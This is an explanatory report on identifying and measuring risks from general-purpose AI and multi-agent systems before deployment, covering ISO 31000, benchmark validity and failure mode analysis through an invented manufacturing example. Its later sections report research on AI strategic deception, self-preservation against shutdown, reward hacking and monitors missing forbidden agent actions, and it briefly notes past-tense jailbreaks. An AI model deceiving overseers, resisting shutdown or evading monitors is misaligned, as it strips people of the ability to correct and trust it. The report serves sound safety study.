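# Identifying risks from general-purpose AI before deployment: valid measurement and staged testing of multi-agent systems

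## What risk identification means for general-purpose AI

Risk identification is the part of risk management in which an organisation finds and describes what could go wrong. The organisation then analyses how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, and decides whether it can accept the risk. An organisation about to deploy general-purpose AI has to do all three while it knows little about how the system will behave in real use.

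General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks, unlike a chess engine, which only plays chess. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, distinguishes models from systems. A model, such as GPT-5, is the trained network itself. A large language model (LLM), for instance, learns from vast quantities of text to predict the next word. A system, such as ChatGPT, is what people use, and it combines one or more models with an interface, filters, web access and other software. Organisations deploy systems, so testing the model alone covers only part of what they need to know.

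Much of the vocabulary for groups of such systems comes from two reports by Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers AI agents that all belong to one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that operate across organisational boundaries.

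### Agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task in a loop. Its language model plans how to proceed, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome and plans again. The software around the model, which the 2026 report calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. It can also pause the loop until a person approves the next step. A fixed sequence of LLM calls has no loop, so it is not an agent, although errors can cascade through it in much the same way.

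A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. Two agents that read and write the same files qualify, even if they never converse. Two running copies of a single design count as two agents because each has its own context. The definition therefore includes systems that nobody set out to build. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and concluded that organisations rarely connected agents by design. Productivity agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. A company that lists its agents one by one could miss this kind of system.

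### Identification, analysis and evaluation

The usual framework for these tasks is ISO 31000, an international guideline for managing any type of risk. BSI's *Risk management* (2018), the British edition, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. The definitions are in a companion vocabulary, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). Identification is "finding, recognizing and describing risks". Analysis determines the nature of a risk and its level, which combines the consequences with their likelihood. Evaluation compares that level with risk criteria, which the organisation should set at the start, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. ISO is working on a third edition of ISO 31000, so the wording may change.

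A hypothetical case from the 2025 report can illustrate all three phases. A manufacturer uses separate agents to forecast demand, buy materials, schedule the factory and book transport. The forecasting agent handles seasonal trends and market indicators well but misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The buying agent uses this figure to place rush orders for 105,000 units. The scheduling agent reassigns workers and books overtime, and the transport agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. The company has committed millions by the time managers notice the error.

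Identification describes what happened there, which is that a misread figure passes from agent to agent and none of them questions it. Analysis estimates how often that would happen and how much it would cost. Suppose (the numbers are purely illustrative) that the company replays 1,000 archived sales reports through a test copy of the system, and a misreading leads to a purchase order in two cases. At 100 reports a year, that is 0.2 failures a year, or one every five years. If each costs $5 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year. But two events are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 failures per thousand reports, or from one failure in 41 years to one every 17 months. Even that range covers only sampling error, and it applies only if next year's reports resemble the archive.

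Evaluation compares this result with the criterion. If the company had decided beforehand to tolerate one such loss in 20 years, the central estimate would be four times too high, but the bottom of the interval would meet the criterion. ISO 31000 allows for several decisions at this point, including doing nothing further, analysing the risk in more depth, considering treatment (ISO's term for modifying a risk) and reconsidering the objectives. The company could replay more reports to analyse the risk further, or treat it by requiring a person to approve any order far above last year's.

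The misreading is a failure mode, a specific way the system can fail. It becomes a risk only when combined with a likelihood and a severity. If a human planner checked every forecast before anyone bought anything, the failure mode would be the same but the risk would be far smaller. ISO defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes unexpected benefits, whereas in the AI literature risk mostly means harm. The 2026 report adds the term "risk factor" for a condition that makes failure more likely, such as agents handing work to each other in imprecise natural language, though an organisation with a risk factor can still deploy successfully.

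"Evaluation" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. To AI researchers, a model evaluation is a test, such as a set of coding problems and the resulting score. Risk evaluation is a decision about whether a risk is tolerable. If the forecasting agent reads 95% of charts correctly, that figure is part of the risk analysis. Whether the other 5% is tolerable in an agent that spends money is a judgment that can't be made from a score alone. Even careful authors use the term inconsistently. Bengio and colleagues treat "risk analysis and evaluation" as a single process and list model evaluation among its methods, alongside audits and field tests. Reid and colleagues explained the difference in a footnote in 2025, but their 2026 report uses "evaluation" for establishing whether a system is fit for purpose, which includes both the test and the decision.

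### Why the early stage is difficult

Before deployment, a system is easy to change. The organisation can swap the model, remove a tool or add an approval step without interrupting anyone's work. Later, other processes depend on the system, and Bengio and colleagues observe that repairs then disrupt operations and that the measures available after deployment have limited effect. But the best evidence about how a system behaves once deployed comes from its actual use.

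Other sources of evidence are weak. The Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary lists historical data, theoretical analysis and expert opinion as possible inputs to risk identification. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little historical data on agents, partly because companies that fear for their reputations seldom publicise failures. Theoretical analysis is also limited. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Expert opinion can mislead because people judge an AI system's competence by analogy with other people. Someone who excels at physics can usually do mathematics, but an LLM may solve expert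 coding problems and then fail to make a basic web page, so good results on hard tasks are not a good reason to skip testing easy ones.

Risks are also hard to identify because a general-purpose system might do so many different things. A chess engine only picks legal moves, so its tester can list the possible outputs in advance, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that reads free text and operates software. The inputs are just as open-ended. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. A tester who had tried only the present tense would have had no reason to suspect this weakness.

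Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. These changes are easy to make, but they weaken the evidence gathered on the old agent. An organisation that keeps improving its system up to the day of release may release a version it has barely tested.

### Origin and scope of the Gradient Institute reports

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned both reports to better understand emerging AI risks for Australia, according to its pages on them, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). The department's summary of the first report wrongly traces the failure modes to "a lack of validity". Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a measurement. It is a quality of the assessment, so a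 lack of it cannot cause agents to fail.

The same four people wrote both Gradient Institute reports, joined by a fifth for the second, so the two reports' agreement is not independent confirmation. Gradient Institute was also an outside reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its own two reports mainly synthesise other people's research and illustrate it with made-up cases like the manufacturer's.

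The first report assumes a governed environment, in which one organisation controls the configuration and deployment of every agent. It covers risk identification and analysis, and leaves evaluation to the organisation. It omits severity on the grounds that impact depends too heavily on the particular deployment. This leaves the analysis incomplete, because determining a level of risk requires both consequences and likelihood. The manufacturer could use the report's methods to estimate the 0.2 failures a year, but not the $5 million. Instead of methods for estimating impact, the report offers questions about how far and how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it would trigger other failures. It gives only general principles for treatment.

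Reid and colleagues say little about deception. They concentrate on unreliable agents because they judged that most organisational risk in 2025 came from too little capability rather than from strategic deception. They do mention agents that withhold information to further their own objectives, and suggest comparing what an agent tells others with what it is known to have in memory. They also expected the balance to shift as models became more capable, so their emphasis is not a finding about later models.

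Unlike the first report, the second does not assume that a single organisation is in charge. For each failure mode, it lists possible controls and identifies who could apply them. It prescribes none, because the same failure may be tolerable in one deployment and ruinous in another. It again leaves the deploying organisation to judge severity. The report covers single-agent failures only as background and excludes interactions between two consumers' agents.

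### Four configurations and three tiers

The 2025 report describes four simplified configurations to help practitioners work out which failures to look for first. The configurations differ in which agents communicate, how goals are split among them, and how specialised and long-lived each agent is.

| Configuration | How it works | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent carries out the whole task | Sorting email and drafting replies | Errors of planning, interpretation and tool use, which every larger system inherits |
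| Orchestrator with delegates | A central agent splits up the task, assigns the parts to specialists and combines the results | A research pipeline | The orchestrator's mistakes reach all the delegates, who generally cannot see the full task |
| Collaborative swarm | Agents with different specialities pursue one goal in frequent discussion, without central control | Joint diagnosis of an infrastructure fault | Groupthink, and agents that reinforce each other's false statements |
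| Distributed task force | Each agent has its own lasting task and coordinates with others when necessary | Separate HR, finance and IT agents | Competition for shared resources, and departmental goals that conflict with the company's |

Reid and colleagues judge that exposure to failure grows with the complexity of the configuration. The manufacturer's four agents come closest to a distributed task force. Yet when Reid and colleagues surveyed practice in mid-2026, the deliberate multi-agent systems they found were mostly coding tools in which one agent hands sub-tasks to temporary worker agents. They had not yet seen an organisation intentionally link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, so they had little field experience of the configuration that worried them most.

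The 2026 report instead sorts systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in the first report. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, for example when one company's procurement agent negotiates with a supplier's fulfilment agent. Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may meet other agents that nobody can vouch for. The deploying organisation can restrict its agent to narrow goals and few tools, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.

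An organisation's tier depends on where it decides to deploy its system, so it can change tiers without changing the technology. Suppose the manufacturer lets its buying agent order directly from suppliers' agents under a marketplace's rules. The system is now federated, although none of the four original agents has changed. The company can no longer inspect or rerun every agent involved, and the mistaken order for 105,000 units goes to a supplier's agent whose owner profits by accepting it. Testing its own agents more thoroughly would not restore its ability to examine the whole system, and individually safe agents may still form an unsafe system.

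For systems that a single organisation controls, the 2025 report recommends four stages of testing, with exposure to real harm rising gradually. In simulations and probing, the agents face simplified scenarios that give first indications of how they behave together. In sandboxed testing, they work under realistic constraints but in isolation from the real environment, as in the replay of archived sales reports. In a pilot, they do real work on a limited scale, with additional safeguards and closer human supervision. In full deployment, the organisation monitors for known failure modes and keeps channels such as user feedback open to learn of others.

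## How to judge whether a risk measure is valid

At every stage of testing, a test's validity depends on the conclusion its score is meant to support. Suppose the manufacturer's forecasting agent reads 95% of the charts in a test set correctly. One manager concludes that it will read about 95% of similar charts correctly next month, another that it understands sales data, and a third that it can trigger purchases without supervision. The first conclusion needs little more than evidence that next month's charts will resemble the test set. The third also needs evidence about what happens when the agent gets a chart wrong.

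The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A single test can yield many inferences, some valid and others not.

### The dispute over construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl described four types of validation after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years working out what developers should investigate before they publish a test. In predictive and concurrent validation, the investigator correlates people's test scores with an independent measure of the same people on a criterion, which is the outcome the investigator wants to know about. For example, an employer can check a typing test against typing on the job. Content validation checks whether the test items sample the subject properly. Construct validation is for attributes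 that have no adequate criterion, such as anxiety, where there is no pure measure against which to check a questionnaire.

For those attributes, Cronbach and Meehl proposed a "nomological network", from a Greek word that Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates as "lawful". The network sets out how a construct should relate to other constructs and to things people can observe. For an anxiety questionnaire, it might predict that scores rise before an exam, fall after successful treatment and have little to do with vocabulary. Each prediction that comes true adds support for the questionnaire and the theory, and a failed one means something is wrong with one or the other.

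Another psychologist, Samuel Messick, later grouped content, criteria and even the social consequences of testing under construct validity. On this view, a typing test's correlation with job performance is further evidence of what the score means. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen objected in 2007 because they thought Messick's approach undervalued practical usefulness. If a test reliably predicts an outcome, an organisation can validly use it for that prediction even while theorists argue about what it measures.

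One reply, *Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), accepted that a developer may interpret scores narrowly, as a record of how well people perform one kind of task, provided the developer labels the test accordingly. The manufacturer's score, for instance, would be called "share of charts read correctly", not "forecasting reliability". Shepard (2016) defended the broad definition against the complaint that it asks for too much. Evaluators can write out the argument from score to decision, as the psychometrician Michael Kane recommended, and investigate its most critical claims first.

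Psychometricians never fully settled how to judge validity, and they have often neglected the work of establishing construct validity. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers quantify construct validity with nomological networks as Cronbach and Meehl advised, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. AI researchers who borrow the theory shouldn't assume that it comes with a well-tested method of application.

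### From a background concept to a measurement

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from political science, where researchers have long had to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. It illustrates the levels with the example of text that demeans social groups.

1. The **background concept** is everything that people might mean by the term. Here it includes all social groups and all senses of "demeaning".
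2. The **systematized concept** is an explicit definition that connects the idea to observable things. The evaluators might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then list linguistic patterns such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Each pattern gets an indicator, which is the number of times it occurs in an output. The sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text.
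3. The **measurement instrument** is the practical means of obtaining those numbers, including the annotators, their guidelines, any classifier and the code that adds up the counts.
4. The **measurement** is the result of applying the instrument to a set of outputs.

Wallach and colleagues then examine the result through seven "lenses". Face validity is whether the measure looks reasonable, and content validity is whether it captures the important parts of the concept. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with established measures of the same or similar concepts, and discriminant validity if it differs from measures of dissimilar ones. It has hypothesis validity if its results confirm what is already known about the concept, and predictive validity if they predict events that are related to the concept but not part of it. Consequential validity, which Messick added, concerns the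 effects of measuring and of using the results.

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument makes faults easier to locate. The definition is at fault if the list of patterns omits common slurs, whereas the instrument is at fault if a bug leaves one pattern out of the total. People with different knowledge can also catch different faults. Without reading any code, someone with a disability might point out that the list ignores the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

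Wallach and colleagues criticise machine learning researchers for often going straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two popular benchmarks for stereotyping gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Some scores for mathematical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

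A valid measure needs the right sample as well as a precise concept. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, describe every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. They warn that estimates based on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, will vastly overstate how common a behaviour is. If the manufacturer's engineers feed the forecasting agent the most confusing charts they can draw and it misreads 30% of them, the engineers still don't know how often it fails on ordinary reports.

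### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim that someone wants to make. Their first example is an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving them is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but poor evidence of human-level reasoning, which includes common sense and the ability to adapt. The wider the gap between the claim and what the evaluator measured, the stronger the evidence has to be.

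They distinguish five kinds of validity, which apply to the chart test as follows.

| Kind | General question | Question about the chart test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all relevant cases? | Does the test set include bar charts, abbreviations such as "K" and poor scans? |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with, or predict, an accepted standard? | Do versions with higher scores cause fewer wrong orders? |
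| Construct | Does the test measure the intended abstract property and nothing else? | Does the score reflect an understanding of sales data, or familiarity with one chart style? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does the agent do as well with live reports, under time pressure? |
| Consequential | What are the effects of using the result, including a wrong one? | Will managers stop checking orders because the score is high? |

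The kinds of validity that need the most work depend on the claim. The evaluator first asks whether the claim concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. If the claim is about the same thing the test measures, content and external validity matter most. If it is about a different observable outcome, the evaluator must also show that the score predicts that outcome. A claim about a construct requires construct validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues divide into structural, convergent and discriminant validity. Structural validity means that the test reflects the construct's internal make-up, such as its sub-skills.

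They apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is fairly good evidence that a system can answer such questions, because experts wrote them and non-experts do much worse. The claim that the system can answer scientific questions in general would need evidence that GPQA scores track other measures, such as results in real graduate exams. A high score gives even less support to a claim about general reasoning, since it may partly reflect specialised knowledge or memorised answers.

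The two frameworks share a co-author, Angelina Wang, and overlap a good deal, but they have different uses. Wallach and colleagues help an evaluator build a measure for a concept, while Salaudeen and colleagues help someone decide what an existing measure can support, as a company that relies on published benchmarks usually must. Salaudeen and colleagues also let the claim determine which kinds of validity deserve scrutiny, whereas Wallach and colleagues do not rank their seven lenses. External validity is one of the five kinds in Salaudeen and colleagues' framework. Wallach and colleagues treat the population and the sampling method separately from their four levels.

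Salaudeen and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Wallach and colleagues, for concentrating on whether a measure fits its intended concept, which can lead people to discard an imperfect measure that would support a narrower claim. The criticism is a little harsh, because Wallach and colleagues ask only for measures that are "sufficiently valid" for a context, with a higher standard when the stakes are high. The claim-centred approach also has a gap, because it requires a nomological network whenever a claim involves a construct, and Salaudeen and colleagues concede that nobody has drawn up an explicit one for AI. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about "coordination" still has to define it first, and the first two levels of Wallach and colleagues' framework are useful for that.

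### Measuring coordination failure

Reid and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that scores coordination by counting messages that express agreement. The manufacturer's four agents can illustrate how such a benchmark could mislead.

The background concept covers anything someone might call a coordination failure. Two agents might order the same parts, or the scheduling agent might book overtime to process materials that the buying agent has cancelled. The company could systematize the concept by defining a coordination failure as agents committing to actions that do not fit together. Indicators of failure could be duplicate orders, commitments that depend on a cancelled step, and agents using different figures for the same quantity.

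Under that definition, the mistaken order for 105,000 units was not a coordination failure, because every agent used the same wrong number and their actions were consistent with each other. The company might accept this and count the misreading as a forecasting error. Or it might widen the definition to include cases in which an agent has access to information that contradicts a shared figure but does not raise it. For example, the buying agent may have had last year's orders on file, which were a tenth of the size. The factory manager should have a say in this choice, because it determines which disasters the measure can detect.

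Suppose the company chooses the wider definition. It measures failures using a script that compares purchase orders, work schedules and transport bookings, plus trained annotators who look for contradictions that no agent raised. The company replays 200 archived orders and finds a failure in 18, or 9%.

The agreement count would be a poor measure here. In the case of the 105,000 units, all the agents might confirm the plan, which would give the team a high score. An agent that questioned the figure would lower the score, even though it would save the company millions. The count also misses coordination through a shared file when agents exchange no messages, and it rises if conversations get longer or the underlying model is especially polite.

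Convergent evidence would come from other ways of measuring coordination. Experienced planners could rate the same 200 replays without seeing the script's results. The company could also give all the information to a single agent and compare its results with the team's. If the single agent does just as badly, poor coordination is probably not the cause of the team's failures. Orders that the script marks as failures should tend to be the ones that the planners rate poorly and the single agent handles better.

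Discriminant evidence would show that the measure is not picking up something else, such as message length or each agent's skill working alone. The measure needn't be completely unrelated to these, since large orders, for example, may be harder to coordinate. But if the failure count rose and fell almost exactly with chart-reading errors, it would mostly be measuring chart reading, which the company could test more cheaply.

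The company can go beyond correlations by changing one thing at a time. These invented results show what a successful check might look like:

| Condition (200 replays each) | Orders with a coordination failure | Agreement messages per order |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 18 | 6 |
| Scheduling agent is not told of cancellations | 61 | 6 |
| Agents have instructions to be more courteous | 19 | 11 |

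Withholding information that agents need to coordinate more than triples the failure count but leaves the agreement count unchanged. Courtesy has the opposite effect.

Under the claim-centred framework, what the company can conclude from the 18 failures depends on what other evidence it has. To claim that about 9% of orders like these involve a coordination failure, it needs good coverage of order types and evidence that replays resemble live work. To claim that a version with fewer failures in replay will waste less money, it needs to compare several versions' replay results with their actual losses. To claim that its agents coordinate well, which is a claim about the construct, it also needs the convergent and discriminant evidence. The company should also consider what its engineers will do once they have to bring the number down, because they might make the agents so cautious that they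 rarely commit to anything.

The agreement count might still be useful as an alarm if unusually unanimous conversations tended to precede bad orders, and Lissitz and Samuelsen would not object to that use. But the pattern could vanish when the company changes the model or rewords a prompt. Without some idea of why unanimity predicts bad orders, the company would have no warning of this and would have to check the relationship again after every change. That is a good practical reason to want construct validity too when systems change this often.

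### Why a consistent score can be wrong

Reliability is the consistency of repeated measurements. Suppose a set of 100 orders contains exactly 10 coordination failures, and the company runs two automated counters over it five times each. Counter A finds 2 failures every time, while Counter B finds 6, 14, 9, 12 and 9.

Counter A is perfectly reliable, but it underestimates how often failures happen by a factor of five. Counter B correctly averages 10, but its results have a standard deviation of about 3, so any single run could be misleading. Repetition helps only Counter B. If its errors are independent, the average of 25 runs would typically be off by about 0.6, while 25 runs of Counter A would still give 2. If Counter A always catches the same fifth of failures, though, it can still correctly rank two versions of the system.

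Unreliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. So a test with a reliability of 0.49 can't correlate with real losses at more than 0.7, however well its questions are chosen.

Reliability is harder to judge for AI systems, as Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. Reliability means that repeated measurements agree if the system has not changed, but an AI system can change in ways an observer doesn't see. If the manufacturer's agents score differently in March and April, the test may be noisy, or an agent may have accumulated new notes in its memory. Restoring the system to a saved state before each run would help to distinguish these explanations.

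### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers attend to construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for some conferences and 2020 to 2024 for others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 experts read those 522 papers, kept 445, and recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

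Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Suppose a company is choosing between two models that score 81% and 84% on a 200-question benchmark. If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. The scores are therefore only weak evidence that the second model is better.

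Reusing questions can cause subtler problems. Maths exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from such an exam would not reveal whether a model struggles with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. It is less clear how well it measures logical reasoning. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

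Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations. These include defining the phenomenon being measured, separately testing any other skill the task requires, such as producing output in a strict format, and analysing models' errors. A buyer could use their checklist to question a benchmark before relying on it.

The review measures what designers report, which is only a rough guide to their benchmarks' validity, since designers may justify a poor benchmark or fail to justify a good one. One expert coded most of the papers alone. Two experts coded a random sample of 46, and their agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at these conferences, and those may be the ones a deploying organisation sees most often.

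### The evidence for loss of control

The five kinds of validity can also help readers assess a whole body of research. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied three of them to 19 studies. They use "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess this risk.

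The review covers eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control. Some studies bear on several properties, so there were 25 pairs of study and property. Three of the authors independently rated the construct, content and external validity of each pair as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was used for each type of validity. One "insufficient" rating made the evidence "speculative". Two "reasonable" ratings, with no "insufficient" one, made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the direction of the evidence. Otherwise, the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The authors then combined the studies of each property and tested how stricter or more generous raters might have changed the outcome.

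| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Judgement | From strict to generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
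| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the reward | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
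| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve an outcome | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has notable flaws. It is not a probability. The most widespread flaw was weak external validity, for which no study earned a "reasonable" rating. In one study of self-preservation, 16 models faced a crisis in which a harmful action was the only way to preserve their goal. The models may have treated the crisis as a puzzle to solve, in which case the results would reveal little about how they behave in ordinary work.

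The ratings also show how much a reliability figure depends on the formula. All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 ratings, two of the three agreed on 29, and all three differed on one. Pairs of raters agreed 73% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common statistic, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Because 78.7% of individual ratings were "proceed with caution", that expected agreement is about 64%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or 0.24 with unrounded inputs, which looks poor. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement at only about 18% for the same ratings and comes out at 0.67. Uuk and colleagues report both. Their raters rarely disagreed by much, but they gave most of the evidence the same label, so the ratings do little to separate better studies from worse ones.

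The raters' judgements were also not entirely independent, because they had some exposure to the same AI-generated lists of possible flaws. The rules for combining ratings are debatable too, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated them. For example, a study that found little situational awareness received the label "highly implausible", the strongest in the review, although its external validity was rated only "proceed with caution". This is odd because the review treats external validity as the critical gap.

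The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025, which it describes as one generation behind the most capable ones. Its conclusion about situational awareness, in particular, should therefore not reassure anyone about current models.

### Can anyone validate a measure of a harm that has never occurred?

Uuk and colleagues left out criterion validity because there is no accepted standard against which to check measures of these properties. But some of the eight can be checked against observable outcomes. Researchers can observe whether people change their minds after talking to an AI system, and one of the studies was a randomised trial that did so. They could compare the results of such trials with what happens in ordinary use. The main difficulty is showing that persuasion or deception leads to a loss of control, because nobody has yet seen one.

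Sceptics have a strong case that no measure can be validated for that step. A criterion study needs cases where the harm occurred and cases where it did not. If the harm has never occurred, the outcome is the same in every case, and the correlation between test scores and outcomes is undefined. One test might rate a system as very dangerous and another might rate it as safe, and the historical record would be consistent with both. Better experiments may not solve this problem, because researchers can't responsibly let a model escape to find out whether their escape test was right. Uuk and colleagues accept that high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties.

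People could then use construct validity to make guesswork look respectable. According to a course text, *Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl themselves complained that many tests had only a network of rationalisations to support them.

Cronbach and Meehl designed construct validation for cases without an adequate criterion. Researchers can derive predictions from a theory of how a harm would come about and check them before the harm happens. For example, if a deception test is valid, models with high scores should also mislead their users more often in new and more realistic settings. If they don't, that is evidence against the test's validity.

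Engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents in a similar way, by dividing an accident into steps and estimating the probability of each. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, recommends borrowing this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, from the nuclear and aerospace industries. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in 1 task in 100, the monitor misses 1 attempt in 50, and 1 missed attempt in 20 does irreversible damage, then the chance of such damage is 1 in 100,000 per task. The company can calculate this even if such damage has never happened, and it can test the first two estimates directly.

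However, the calculation depends on the theory being right. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's blind spots and miss half of the attempts that matter. The chance of irreversible damage would then be 1 in 4,000, which is 25 times higher. The analysts may also have overlooked a route to disaster, and no amount of data on the steps they considered would reveal it.

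A regulator who requires criterion validity before acting has to wait until the harm has happened. That is a good reason to take precautions on weaker evidence, though it doesn't strengthen the evidence.

On balance, the sceptics are right that analysts can argue for an overall probability of an unprecedented harm but can't validate it the way an insurer validates a forecast of car accidents. Narrower conclusions can be tested, as their opponents argue. Suppose a company gives an agent a reason to disable its approval step in 1,000 replays, and the agent never tries. If the replays are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of attempts under those conditions is below about 0.3%. It can't conclude that the agent will never resist oversight, or even that the rate would stay below 0.3% if the agent could detect that it was no longer being tested.

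## Finding failure modes by analysis before any test

An estimate of risk covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. The manufacturer can measure how often its forecasting agent misreads a chart only after someone has considered that it might. People can do much of this thinking on paper, before they build a test or even the system itself. They list the ways the system could fail and what each failure would lead to. The list contains no measured failure rates, but testers can use it to decide what to measure.

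### Breaking down the work

Reid and colleagues suggest starting with task decomposition, which means following a plausible job from beginning to end and noting which agents depend on which others. At the manufacturer, the buying, scheduling and transport agents all depend, directly or indirectly, on one number from the forecasting agent. That agent is a single point of failure because the company has no backup for what it does.

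The next step, role-based capability mapping, is to list the minimum abilities each agent needs, separately from those that are merely useful. In Reid and colleagues' version, the forecasting agent must extract figures from charts accurately. The buying and scheduling agents must notice requests that differ sharply from past ones, such as a tenfold increase. The transport agent must check that the factory could produce the volume due to be shipped. Each entry suggests a test. For example, the forecasting agent could be given charts with different scales, label positions and number formats, such as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00".

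The map's weakness is that someone has to think of the abilities to include. Reid and colleagues suggest asking what the company would require of a person in the same role. That works well for the buying agent, since any experienced buyer would query a tenfold jump, but badly for the forecasting agent, because no employer asks applicants whether they can tell 10.5 from 105. Reid and colleagues also drew up their map after inventing the accident, so it can't show that an analyst would have foreseen the misreading.

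### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older engineering method that makes the search more systematic. Engineers go through a system part by part. For each part they write down its function, the ways it could fail to perform that function, the causes and effects of each failure, and how anyone would notice. In a common version they also score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to get a priority number. With invented scores, part of the manufacturer's table might look like this:

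| Agent | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Misreads a figure by a factor of ten | All other agents plan for the wrong demand | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Buying | Orders a quantity that doesn't match the forecast | Shortage or surplus | 7 | 2 | 4 | 56 |
| Scheduling | Assigns one machine to two jobs | A day's delay | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
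| Transport | Books trucks for the wrong date | Late delivery | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |

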